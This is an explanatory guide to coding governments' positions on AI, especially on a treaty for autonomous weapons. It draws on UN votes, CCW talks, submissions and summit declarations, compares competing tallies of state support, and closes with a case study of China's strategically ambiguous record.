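# How to code government positions on AI from diplomatic statements, votes and working papers

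## What counts as a government's position on AI, and where governments state it

Governments state their positions on artificial intelligence in speeches at the United Nations, in votes, in papers they submit to treaty talks and in declarations they sign at summits. To code a government's position, a researcher reads this material and assigns the government to a category, such as "supports a treaty" or "opposes a treaty", so that others can count governments, compare them and track them over time. The longest record concerns autonomous weapons systems, which have been on the UN's agenda since 2013. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition.

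Sources from the same months of 2026 give different counts of how many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. One reason is that people use the word "position" for what a government prefers, what it says and what it would sign, which are not always the same.

### Preferring, saying and signing

A government's position is what it would accept or reject on a defined question at a given time. Whether Finland accepts a ban on anti-personnel mines is specific enough to code, but whether it favours arms control is too loose. The date matters because positions change. Finland had joined the treaty that bans these mines, but in 2025 it moved to leave, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine. All six cited security concerns, according to Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace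 Research Institute.

Outsiders can observe only a government's stated position, meaning what it says in public on the question. This can leave out much of its full view without any intent to deceive. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed state representatives from every UN regional group in confidence and found them weighing considerations that seldom come up in open debate, where the choice can seem to be simply whether to negotiate a treaty. Some thought a treaty premature while nobody knows how armies will mostly use these weapons. Some cared chiefly about whether the states most likely to build them would take part. Some would accept a modest non-binding text now as a step towards more, while others feared that unambitious governments would treat such a text as final.

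Treating a government as a single actor is a simplification, because its ministries can have different priorities. Interviewees told Blanchard and Goussac that a foreign ministry in charge of the issue tends to put humanitarian risks first, while a defence ministry tends to put military usefulness first. A conflict between a diplomat's speech and an army's strategy paper may therefore reflect the priorities of two ministries rather than insincerity.

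A government can take part in negotiating a treaty without supporting or signing the result. In 2017 the Netherlands was the only NATO member to join the negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it then cast the only vote against the text. A coder who had read the Dutch statements would not have mistaken attendance for support, because the delegation said at the start of the session that it could not sign a text incompatible with its NATO obligations. Ebo and Prizeman, two UN disarmament officials, also note in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) that a state can let a treaty text through without objecting and then never join the treaty.

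### Codes, codebooks and trackers

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. It called the current draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

A code is the category that a coder, who may be a person or a program, gives to such a statement. One possible code is "supports a legally binding instrument", meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties. Such an instrument may prohibit some weapons, restrict others or do both, so a state can support one without supporting a ban. The codebook is the set of written rules for choosing the code. It might specify whether joining Brazil's statement counts as much as a speech in a country's own name. A tracker is an up-to-date public list of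 each state's position. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, runs one.

Reliability is whether the same material gets the same code from different coders, or from one coder on different days. If one person files Brazil's statement under "supports a treaty" and a colleague files it under "unclear", reliability is poor. Validity is whether the code measures the position it claims to measure. If the codebook counts every call for negotiations as support for a treaty, reliability will be perfect, but the code may not be valid, because "instrument" is a deliberately open word. The group's mandate, reprinted in the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, asks for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so a government could join Brazil's statement while hoping for a political declaration.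 The code would then record willingness to negotiate as support for a treaty.

For autonomous weapons, the obvious categories are the four options that governments put forward during the 2018 talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists them as a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no further legal measures. A later chair's summary added that the options do not necessarily exclude one another. This makes it hard to assign each country a single option, since a government can sincerely back a declaration this year and a treaty later.

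### Geneva, where one objection is enough

Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The parties discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets for ten days a year. Its mandate requires it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman explain that consensus means no state formally objects, which is a weaker condition than agreement.

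Under this rule, one government can stop a text that every other government would accept. Human Rights Watch (2021), an advocacy group that favours a treaty, complained after the CCW's 2021 Review Conference that a few countries had prevented progress on autonomous weapons in this way. Governments can also use procedural objections to hold up talks. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted observers' participation, and the annual meeting went ahead in informal mode. Such an objection is good evidence of how willing Russia is to let the talks proceed, but poor evidence of which limits on weapons it could accept.

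Silence is harder to interpret than objection. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, so opposition looks isolated when a wider group shares it. The CCW's consensus rule lets states do the same. A government that expects another to block a treaty can probably also call for one at little risk. No source documents this in the autonomous weapons talks, and it would be hard to document, but a coder should keep the possibility in mind.

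Reports of consensus also tend to overstate how many governments agreed. When the GGE adopted a text in September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties in total, and 85 of them are on the list of participants for their annual meeting in November 2025. Attendance in September may well have been higher, since the November meeting lasted one day and dealt with administrative matters, but some of the 128 were very likely absent and counted as agreeing only because they did not object.

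Written working papers are often better evidence than the floor debate. The parties dropped the general debate from that November 2025 meeting and allowed working papers instead. The final report lists nineteen, one from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the rest from single states or groups of states. Cuba and Venezuela submitted theirs only in Spanish, so a coder who reads only English would have missed both.

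### New York, where majorities decide

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, including those outside the CCW, and a majority can adopt a decision over objections. Two of its committees matter for AI. The First Committee covers disarmament and votes often. At the session that opened in September 2025, it voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted, by Ebo and Prizeman's count, and held 160 further votes on single paragraphs. The Second Committee covers economic and development questions, including civilian AI, and usually adopts texts without a vote, so a recorded vote there is a sign of disagreement. One example is the November 2026 vote on an AI governance draft to which the United States and the European Union objected, reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*.

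Unlike consensus, voting records a separate yes, no or abstention from each government that takes part. However, a yes vote commits a government to little, because General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations and their sponsors can word them to attract votes. Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees said that governments that want a treaty have deliberately kept the New York discussions modest, so as not to lose a small group of mostly Western states that regard the CCW as the only proper forum. A yes vote on a resolution drafted with that aim shows support only for more talks. Some interviewees distrusted such majorities, which they said gave a false impression of global consensus.

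Governments can qualify a vote, or their decision to join a consensus, in an explanation of vote, a short speech before or after the decision. In 2013 Britain and France joined the consensus on a First Committee resolution on disarmament and development, then told the committee that they doubted its central claim, that disarmament and development have a "symbiotic relationship". Coding only the outcome would wrongly count both countries as supporters of that claim.

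### Leaders' speeches, written submissions and summits

Each September, heads of state and government address the UN General Assembly in the General Debate. They choose their own subjects, and the debate ends without a decision. A passage on AI is therefore evidence that a government considers the subject worth including in a short speech, but only occasionally evidence of its position on a defined question, such as whether rules for autonomous weapons should be binding. The absence of a passage means very little, because a leader may have more urgent subjects to cover, such as a war on the country's border.

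Governments come closer to answering a set question in their written submissions to the UN Secretary-General. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed a resolution, championed by Austria, that asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, and a report followed in July 2024. A second round, on military uses of AI more broadly, led to a report in June 2025. A submission doesn't need other states' agreement, and ministries have time to clear the wording, so submissions are the most likely place to find a government's reasons. However, they are a self-selected sample, because governments with little interest in the subject need not write. The right code for a state with no clear public position anywhere is "undeclared" rather than "neutral", because neutrality is itself a position.

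At AI summits, the hosts arrange a declaration and the guests endorse it or decline. The Netherlands and South Korea launched one series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and France hosted talks on human control of AI-enabled weapons around its AI Action Summit in February 2025. Hosts want many endorsements, and general wording helps to get them. In the document from the 2024 REAIM summit, participants affirmed that military AI must comply with international law, but they committed only to further discussion of measures to ensure responsible use.

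A state's absence from a list of endorsers needs as much care as its presence. The REAIM hosts did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024, so its absence from those texts is not evidence of what it thought of them. Officials from several other states told Blanchard and Goussac that they had stayed out of certain initiatives because they did not want those initiatives to take over a role that belongs to the UN. A coder who treats these states' absences as opposition to the content would misread an objection to the venue.

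### Who uses the results

Diplomats use position data to decide whom to approach and with what wording. Names matter more to them than totals, since many of them think an agreement without the main military powers, usually meaning China, India, Russia and the United States, would achieve little. Campaigners also need a country-by-country list for lobbying, as well as a headline number, which others then repeat. For example, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) uses Stop Killer Robots' tally of states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Such a broad category suits a campaign looking for governments to win over better than it suits a scholar.

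Scholars want codes that mean the same thing in 2016 and 2026, and rules that another team could apply to the same documents. They can usually wait for these. Forecasters can't wait, and they have the narrower task of predicting what a named government will do at a particular meeting, under that meeting's decision rule. In a forum that decides by consensus, they need to know which few governments are most likely to object, and codes for the other hundred or so add almost nothing. For a General Assembly vote, covering all members matters more than knowing a few well, and a rough count is enough.

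### The autonomous weapons talks, 2013 to 2026

The dates up to 2025 follow Blanchard and Goussac and Digital Watch.

- **2013:** CCW parties agree, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, to hold informal expert meetings. These run from 2014 to 2016.
- **2016:** The parties set up the GGE.
- **2019:** The GGE adopts eleven guiding principles, among them that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. It leaves open the choice between a treaty and the other options.
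- **2021:** The GGE fails to reach consensus on conclusions or recommendations.
- **2022:** Austria delivers a joint statement for 70 states in the First Committee, which opens a second track in New York.
- **2023:** The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on the subject. In Geneva the GGE receives its mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument".
- **2024:** The GGE's Dutch chair starts a "rolling text", a draft that delegations revise from session to session. The Secretary-General repeats a call for a treaty by 2026.
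- **2025:** States hold informal consultations in New York in May. In September Brazil delivers the statement for 42 countries.
- **2026:** In September the GGE adopts a text, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In November the CCW's Seventh Review Conference extends the GGE's work through 2028, with the legal status of any result still undecided.

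## Turning a statement into a code

In the autumn of 2026, campaigners and journalists were using four different totals for government support on autonomous weapons: 76, 98, 130 and 163. All four can be right, because each measures something different. A coder who works by hand therefore has to decide what to measure before reading any speeches. Most later choices, such as whose words count and for how long, depend on that decision.

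### The question, and four counts from 2026

In the question "Does this government support a treaty on autonomous weapons?", "support" could mean signing a treaty, negotiating one, or negotiating one from a particular draft in a particular forum.

The smallest total, 76, uses the most specific criterion. It is Automated Decision Research's September 2026 count of states that supported negotiating an instrument on the basis of the GGE's draft text. The same organisation counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument at any time since its monitoring began. Stop Killer Robots, which monitored the CCW Review Conference in November, counted 98 states that Jurist describes as "supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument". Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of states that voted for a First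 Committee resolution in October.

| Total | Question | Material | Period | Group statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 (September) | Does the state support negotiating an instrument, of whatever legal form, on the basis of the GGE text? | National and joint statements | Statements on drafts from May 2025 to 31 August 2026 | Count for each signatory or member |
| 130 (September) | Has the state ever expressed general support for a binding instrument? | Automated Decision Research's tracker | Since monitoring began | No rule given with the total |
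| 163 (October) | Did the state vote for the First Committee resolution? | Recorded vote | One vote | Irrelevant, since each state votes for itself |
| 98 (November) | Does the state support negotiating a binding instrument, or is it open to doing so? | Campaign monitoring of the Review Conference | Up to the conference's mid-point | Jurist reports no rule |

The count of 98 almost certainly includes states that spoke only through a group. ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, bases the count on support expressed at the conference, which was then in its fourth day. Only 53 states had spoken for themselves by the final morning of the GGE's last five-day session.

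Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 have never explicitly supported a legal instrument, so they are not among the 130. More than 54 of the 130 are therefore missing from the 76. Some of these may dislike the text, but others have probably never commented on it. States that are not party to the CCW have little occasion to discuss a Geneva draft, and only six of them are among the 76.

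So the rise from 76 in September to 98 in November does not mean that 22 governments changed their minds, and support did not fall from 130 to 98 either. The count of 163 is an even weaker measure of support for a treaty, since a government can vote for a resolution while doubting the case for a treaty. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Canada said it was pleased to have supported the 2023 resolution and that it was unclear what a new treaty would entail.

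People often leave out the coder's question when they repeat a number. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* already omits "open to", and the EFE report describes 98 countries as supporting a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives the 76 directly after a sentence about negotiating a legally binding instrument, so most readers will assume that the 76 support one. Anyone who reuses a published total should first look up what the coder asked.

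These differences can have practical consequences. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties, 65 or more, can have a negotiating conference convened without consensus. Seventy of the 76 states are parties, so there seem to be enough votes. But Brazil's updated joint statement, which 47 countries supported, refers to negotiations "within the CCW" and to working with all delegations towards a consensus outcome. The count of 76 doesn't show whether those governments would go ahead over the objections of Russia and the United States.

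### Sentence, statement or state

The unit is the thing that receives the code, usually a sentence, a whole statement, or a state in a given year.

Coding each sentence separately suits research on arguments, such as how governments talk about human control. In its 2024 submission to the UN, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), Russia wrote that humans should have control over the operation of autonomous weapons, and also that there were "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on them. Coded by sentence, Russia gets one mark for human control and one against new rules. Averaging these marks into one score would wrongly make Russia look moderate on the treaty question.

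Coding whole statements avoids this. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report* (2024) opens its summary of Argentina's submission with one line stating that Argentina supports negotiating a legally binding instrument. The line leaves out Argentina's reasons, but it is enough to code whether Argentina supports such an instrument.

Statements are still a poor unit for counting, because some governments speak far more than others and would carry more weight in a tally. At the GGE's March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research recorded interventions from 49 countries, with Russia speaking most often. Among the 26 most active speakers, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Opponents made up nearly a third of these speakers, but *The Political Landscape* (2025), which draws on the same tracker, counts only 12 opponents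 among 195 countries.

For most purposes, the best unit to code is a state in a given year. The coder collects everything a government said that year, codes each statement, and combines the codes under a written rule, such as using the latest statement that directly addresses the question. For example, Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries, reports that in 2014 Belarus called itself "flexible" about a new treaty. In 2019 it opposed the indiscriminate use of fully autonomous weapons, but that position doesn't address a treaty. Yearly coding records Belarus as open in 2014 and undeclared in 2019, whereas a single code for the whole period would force the coder to drop one of the two.

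### Three category schemes

The simplest scheme has three codes: supports a legally binding instrument, does not support one, and undeclared. Automated Decision Research uses it, and in April 2025 the totals were 129, 12 and 54. *The Political Landscape* relabels the 54 as "undecided", which is a claim about what those governments think and not just about what they have said in public.

This scheme is quick and produces clear totals, but it groups together governments that want different things. It counts both Russia and the United States as opponents, although Russia rejected new restrictions altogether in its 2024 submission, while the United States proposed in November 2026 that the GGE work for five more years on a non-binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). That difference could matter a great deal by 2028, because the GGE's new mandate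 leaves the legal form open until the drafting is done.

The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, published a different scheme that sorts states into three camps, based on the submissions to the Secretary-General, First Committee debates and GGE working papers. Traditionalists, such as Israel, Russia and the United States, consider existing law sufficient. Prohibitionists, such as Serbia and Kiribati, want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons outright. Dualists, such as Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands, want a treaty that bans some uses and regulates the rest.

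The camps introduce the debate well but make awkward codes, because they combine two questions: how much to prohibit, and whether doing so requires a new treaty. The Lieber Institute observes that traditionalists and dualists both favour prohibiting some uses and regulating others, but differ over whether current law is adequate. Canada welcomes the mix of prohibition and regulation but doubts the need for a treaty, so it is a dualist on the first question and close to a traditionalist on the second. The line between prohibitionists and dualists is also unclear. The treaty language quoted from Kiribati would ban systems triggered by a person's presence, and dualists would also ban weapons that explicitly target people.

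Blanchard and Goussac treat the scope of the obligations, the legal form of the result, the forum and the timing as separate choices, rather than sorting governments into camps. A coder can give each choice its own code. New Zealand, for example, told the UN in 2024 that it supports non-binding guidelines or declarations as steps towards a binding instrument, and in October 2026 it co-sponsored a proposal to negotiate a CCW protocol. The coder enters "binding, with non-binding measures acceptable in the meantime" under "form" and "CCW" under "forum". For the United States, the coder enters "non-binding" under "form", "CCW" under "forum" and five more years under "timing".

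Coding each dimension separately takes a lot of work. Four dimensions for 193 UN members make 772 cells a year, and most will stay empty because few governments have said anything about dimensions such as timing. Separate dimensions also don't produce a headline number. They are still usually the better choice, because a researcher can later reduce the "form" codes to support, oppose and undeclared, but can't recover the dimensions from a list of supporters and opponents.

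### Who speaks for the state

*A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States’ Views* (2020), from Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (HLS PILAC), requires at minimum that a speaker appear capable, under international legal methods, of having their views attributed to the state. Its material ranges from statements made expressly on a state's behalf at the UN to press reports of what officials said. The researchers also searched government websites, in each country's own languages where they could read them.

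Besides this test for what goes into the file, a coder needs a rule for cases where two sources in the file disagree, as they do for Canada. In December 2019, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed the foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. But Human Rights Watch noted in the same entry that Canadian officials had not supported calls to negotiate a treaty.

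Coding by the most senior speaker would make Canada a supporter in 2019, but Trudeau was telling a minister what to work towards, not telling other governments what Canada would accept. Canada's later submission to the UN also fits the officials' version better. More than four years after the instruction, it described a binding instrument as one option among several and did not endorse it.

In Belgium the disagreement was between parliament and the ministry. In July 2018 parliament passed a resolution supporting a ban on the use of these weapons. Human Rights Watch reported that by August 2020 officials had still not proposed a treaty, though in November 2019 they had acknowledged that a prohibition would need international support. A parliament doesn't conduct treaty talks, so a coder following a strict codebook would exclude the resolution and code Belgium as undeclared for those years.

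The Belgian government eventually adopted parliament's view. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that Belgium and six other states formally proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new CCW protocol in 2027. The resolution was therefore a good guide to Belgium's position in 2026, though not to what its diplomats would say in 2019. Trudeau's instruction had not had a comparable effect by 2024, and two cases are too few to say which outcome is typical.

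A reasonable rule is to code a government's position from what it tells other governments, and to record domestic signals, such as resolutions and ministerial instructions, in a separate field. Forecasters can then check whether those signals predict anything.

Sometimes one person holds two roles. In 2017 Juan Manuel Santos, then president of Colombia, endorsed a declaration by Nobel Peace laureates that called for a ban. Human Rights Watch dates Colombia's own call for a treaty to April 2018, which implies that it did not treat the president's signature as the state's. That seems right, because Santos signed as a laureate.

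### Group statements

The rule for coding group statements is likely to change the totals more than any other rule in the codebook. In 2020 Human Rights Watch listed 30 countries that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It also reported that the Non-Aligned Movement, with about 125 members, had called several times since 2018 for a binding instrument containing "prohibitions and regulations". It described this as a group statement and did not add the members to the list. Adding them would have made the list at least four times as long.

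In 2020, for example, Human Rights Watch wrote that Burkina Faso had not supported calls for a ban treaty, although a group of African states had recommended negotiating a binding instrument in 2018. In its count of 76, Automated Decision Research attributes African Group statements to the group's members that are parties to the CCW, including Burkina Faso. Burkina Faso could therefore move from non-supporter to supporter without making a new statement of its own, although the two classifications cover slightly different questions.

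Some group statements are better evidence of a member's position than others. The strongest evidence is a list of named countries, such as the 47 behind Brazil's updated statement in September 2026, because each government had to agree to be listed. Alignment by name is nearly as strong. HLS PILAC files several European Union statements under Albania, which is not an EU member, because Albania formally aligned itself with them. It notes only that Angola's views "may be reflected" in statements of the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement. It uses the same wording for states that only took part in a meeting that adopted a report.

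Standing groups are the difficult case. A member that disagrees may let a statement pass because the subject matters little to it and a quarrel with its neighbours would cost more. Ignoring these statements altogether would also be a mistake, because small delegations often rely on a group to speak for them. A codebook can handle this with three instructions:

- Treat a state that signs or aligns by name as if it had made the statement itself.
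- Give the members of a standing group a separate code, "supports through group only", and publish totals with and without them.
- Let a state's own statement on the same question override the group's.

### Dates, and when a position lapses

A list by Stop Killer Robots (2020) gives the date each country called for a ban, such as 24 October 2019 for Namibia. That is good practice, but a reader who wants to know where a country stands now also needs the date it last repeated the call. Bolivia called for a ban in April 2015. By August 2020 it had made no other comment on the subject and had attended only one of the CCW meetings, yet it was still listed among the 30 countries calling for a ban.

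If positions never lapse, Bolivia stays in the count permanently. A total built this way falls only if the coder removes governments that reverse themselves, and after some years it hardly rises. Automated Decision Research's total of supporters rose from 129 in April 2025 to 130 in September 2026. Over much the same period, the number of states ready to negotiate on the GGE text reached 46 by the end of 2025 and then 76, a change in the debate that the cumulative total doesn't show.

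A short window, by contrast, would drop governments that haven't restated their position recently, such as one whose small foreign ministry skipped a session. A sensible compromise is to let a position stand until the government contradicts it, but to mark it "unconfirmed" after a change of government or after three years without a repetition. Three years is a judgement call. It roughly matches the last GGE mandate, which ran from the end of 2023 to 2026, so every party would have had several sessions to speak.

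A record of support for a draft should also include the draft's date. The 76 states commented on similar but not identical versions of the text, and in September 2026 the African Group referred specifically to the version under discussion at the start of the week. The GGE adopted its text at the end of that week. A coder should check what changed before treating support for one version as support for the next.

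Missing signatures raise a similar problem. In September 2025, 42 countries backed Brazil's joint statement, and two months later 44 backed the working paper based on it. Automated Decision Research counts 46 countries across the two, which implies that two of the original 42 did not sign the paper. A delay in their capitals is a more likely explanation than a change of position, so it is probably right to keep counting them as supporters, but the codebook should state that rule.

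### Silence

HLS PILAC's entry for Andorra reads "No responsive results identified". This careful wording describes the result of a search. It leaves open what Andorra thinks, and whether Andorra has said something that the researchers didn't find.

Many governments have spoken about autonomous weapons without saying whether they support a treaty. Botswana told the General Assembly in 2018 that people should not leave critical decisions about taking life to machines, but as of 2020 it had not taken a position on a treaty. Its concern about machines is not enough to establish support for one, because Russia also wants humans to have control and yet rejects new rules. Bangladesh had supported holding talks and first attended them in 2019, but did not make a statement there. Botswana and Bangladesh are both undeclared on the treaty question.

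The coder's wording can blur the difference between silence and refusal. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2020 that Cambodia "has not supported" proposals for a ban treaty. The entry contains neither a call for a treaty nor an objection to one, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that Cambodia was opposed. Australia's entry does record a refusal. The government saw no need for a treaty, and its foreign minister had called a ban "premature".

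It helps to divide "undeclared" governments into three groups: those for which the coder found no statement, those that spoke about autonomous weapons but not about the question, and those that addressed the question without answering it. The last group deserves the most attention. Five of the 26 most active speakers in March 2026 were undeclared, and since they had plenty of chances to answer, some may be vague on purpose.

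### A model codebook entry

The entry below applies these rules to Canada's 2024 submission.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the government support negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems? |
| Codes | Supports; open; opposes; undeclared |
| Rule for "open" | The government says that it could accept a binding instrument. Mentioning one in a list of options is not enough. |
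| Rule for "opposes" | The government concludes that no binding instrument is needed, or that negotiating one is premature. Asking what it would add is not enough. |
| Key passage | Canada recognises "various options", including a binding instrument, but finds it "unclear at this stage what gaps" a new instrument would fill. |
| **Code** | **Undeclared: addressed the question without answering it** |
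| Speaker | The government, in its own name, writing to the UN |
| Group statements | Canada supported the 2022 joint statement in the First Committee. Filed separately; no effect on this code. |
| Scope | Prohibit systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law; require "appropriate" human involvement in the rest |
| Form | Would support consensus principles; undeclared on a treaty |
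| Forum | Treats the GGE as the main forum; does not rule out others |
| Date and review | 2024. Review at the next national statement, after a change of government, or in 2027. |

A second coder could reasonably code Canada as "open", on the grounds that a government with a firm objection would not have listed a treaty among the options. The rule for "open" is meant to settle this disagreement in advance. The choice of code affects the totals, because a count of states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument would include Canada under the second coder's reading but not under the first.

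The scope row should not influence the code, because a government can agree with every rule in a text and still prefer to keep it non-binding. The *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* argues that the GGE's draft text is substantively in line with what Canada has said it wants. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that Canada wants the text to be binding.

The review date has in effect passed, since Trudeau left office in March 2025. Until the coder finds a statement from the new government, the 2024 entry stands and entries for later years should read "undeclared, unconfirmed".

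## When governments are vague on purpose

Some governments use strategic ambiguity, which means staying vague on purpose so that they can choose between policies later. China is the standard example in the talks on autonomous weapons. Since 2016 it has supported a binding protocol and called for a ban, but it has also defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few armies would want them, and abstained on resolutions that most states supported. A coder has to code that record without knowing how much of the vagueness China intended.

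### What a government gains

Vagueness lets a government keep its options open while it finds out how useful autonomous weapons are. According to Human Rights Watch, India said in March 2019 that responsibility for developing and deploying them "should rest with the concerned state", but also spoke of "strengthening international regulations". India could later cite the first phrase to oppose a treaty or the second to support one.

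Vagueness also holds coalitions together. States that disagree about whether a text should be binding can still draft it together if they postpone that question, as the GGE's new mandate does. A government with partners on both sides has the same reason to be vague in its own statements.

Home audiences matter too, since the word "ban" may appeal more to voters than to a defence ministry. In its June 2019 coalition platform, Finland's new government sought to ban weapons based on AI. A year later, Human Rights Watch still found no Finnish support for a treaty.

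Finally, a government can delay a commitment by attaching a condition to it. In October 2018 Finland told the General Assembly that states should not ban these weapons before agreeing on their characteristics. By then, states had discussed definitions for more than four years without agreeing on one. In a forum that decides by consensus, a government that makes its support conditional on an agreed definition can also help block that definition.

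### Vagueness with other causes

A government may be vague because its ministries haven't settled the matter, because it has few diplomats or little interest, or because it spoke through a group.

Lack of staff or interest is usually the easiest cause of vagueness to recognise. Honduras commented on autonomous weapons only once, in April 2018, when it raised subjects such as proliferation and accountability but not a treaty. Nothing about that suggests it was vague on purpose. China attended every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019 and submitted detailed papers, so it clearly had the staff to take a definite position.

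Group wording is harder to judge because outsiders rarely learn which member wanted it. In 2022 Germany and six other European states proposed outlawing lethal systems "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a women's peace organisation's newsletter on the talks. Read literally, this covers only the very small class of weapons that are outside both. Any of the seven governments might have insisted on "completely", so a coder shouldn't treat the phrase as evidence of German strategy.

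Indecision is the most difficult cause to rule out, because it can produce exactly the same words as strategy.

### China's record, 2016 to 2025

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (December 2016), China supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems), modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. It also objected to "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners favour, as too vague.

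China's next paper, in April 2018, did not repeat this support. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, compared the two that month. As Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted, the second paper only called for full consideration of how general legal norms apply. It also listed five characteristics of the weapons under discussion:

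- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

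On 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed China as one of four new countries on its list of those calling for a ban, which now had 26 countries. When the campaign asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said use, but not development or production. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of the meeting, Wareham (2018) put an asterisk next to China's name and explained the limit in a note.

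The 2016 paper had also mentioned only "use", though many readers took this reply as a retreat. The blinding lasers protocol bans use and transfer but not development or production. China's call was still much narrower than some others. Algeria, for example, had asked in 2016 for a ban that also covered design, development, testing and acquisition.

The definition limits the ban more than the word "use" does. A weapon with an off switch lacks the third characteristic, and one that can tell a tank from a bus probably lacks the fourth. Kania pointed out that a ban on weapons with all five characteristics could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise the rest. She also quoted a 2011 Chinese military dictionary that defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. This is a different term, so the entry doesn't contradict the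 diplomats, but it shows that a much broader definition was available.

In October 2018 China asked the General Assembly for "new international rules and norms developed through negotiations", which could mean a treaty or something weaker. Human Rights Watch found that by August 2020 China had not explicitly repeated its call for a ban treaty.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have all five characteristics, and states "could consider" a legal instrument to prohibit them. Acceptable weapons are "always under human control", and humans can suspend them at any time. China would let each country decide how to regulate acceptable weapons, unlike the governments that want one treaty to prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest.

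The two categories leave a gap. Suppose an army can switch a weapon off but nobody controls it while it searches for targets. It lacks one of the five characteristics, so China's proposed prohibition would not cover it. But it is not always under human control, so it does not qualify as acceptable either. China could later put such weapons in either category without contradicting its paper.

Since then China has made its support for a binding instrument conditional. In a 2024 statement it said it would support one "when conditions are ripe", and in October 2025 it told the First Committee it would do so "when the conditions are mature". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) interprets the condition as prior consensus on definitions and scope, which China can itself withhold. It also finds that China kept its demand for all five characteristics through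 the GGE's 2025 sessions.

China's votes do little to clarify its position, because it may have abstained over the resolutions' content or over handling the subject in New York. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), it was one of 8 states that abstained on the 2023 resolution, which 164 states supported and 5 opposed. It abstained again in November 2025, when the text asked CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Three weeks later, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's annual meeting called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported further discussion there. The paper gives more space to mine clearance than to autonomous weapons and does not call for a ban or a binding instrument on them.

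Reasonable coding rules produce different answers from this one record:

| Coding rule | Evidence used | Code for China |
|---|---|---|
| Any past call for a ban counts | Call of 13 April 2018 | Supports a ban |
| A ban must include development and production | Reply to the campaign, April 2018 | Does not support a ban |
| Use the latest statement on a binding instrument; ignore conditions | First Committee, October 2025 | Supports a binding instrument |
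| Use the same statement; conditions count | First Committee, October 2025 | Open to a binding instrument |
| Use votes only | Abstentions in 2023 and 2025 | Undeclared |
| Use the latest document only | Working paper, 27 November 2025 | Undeclared |

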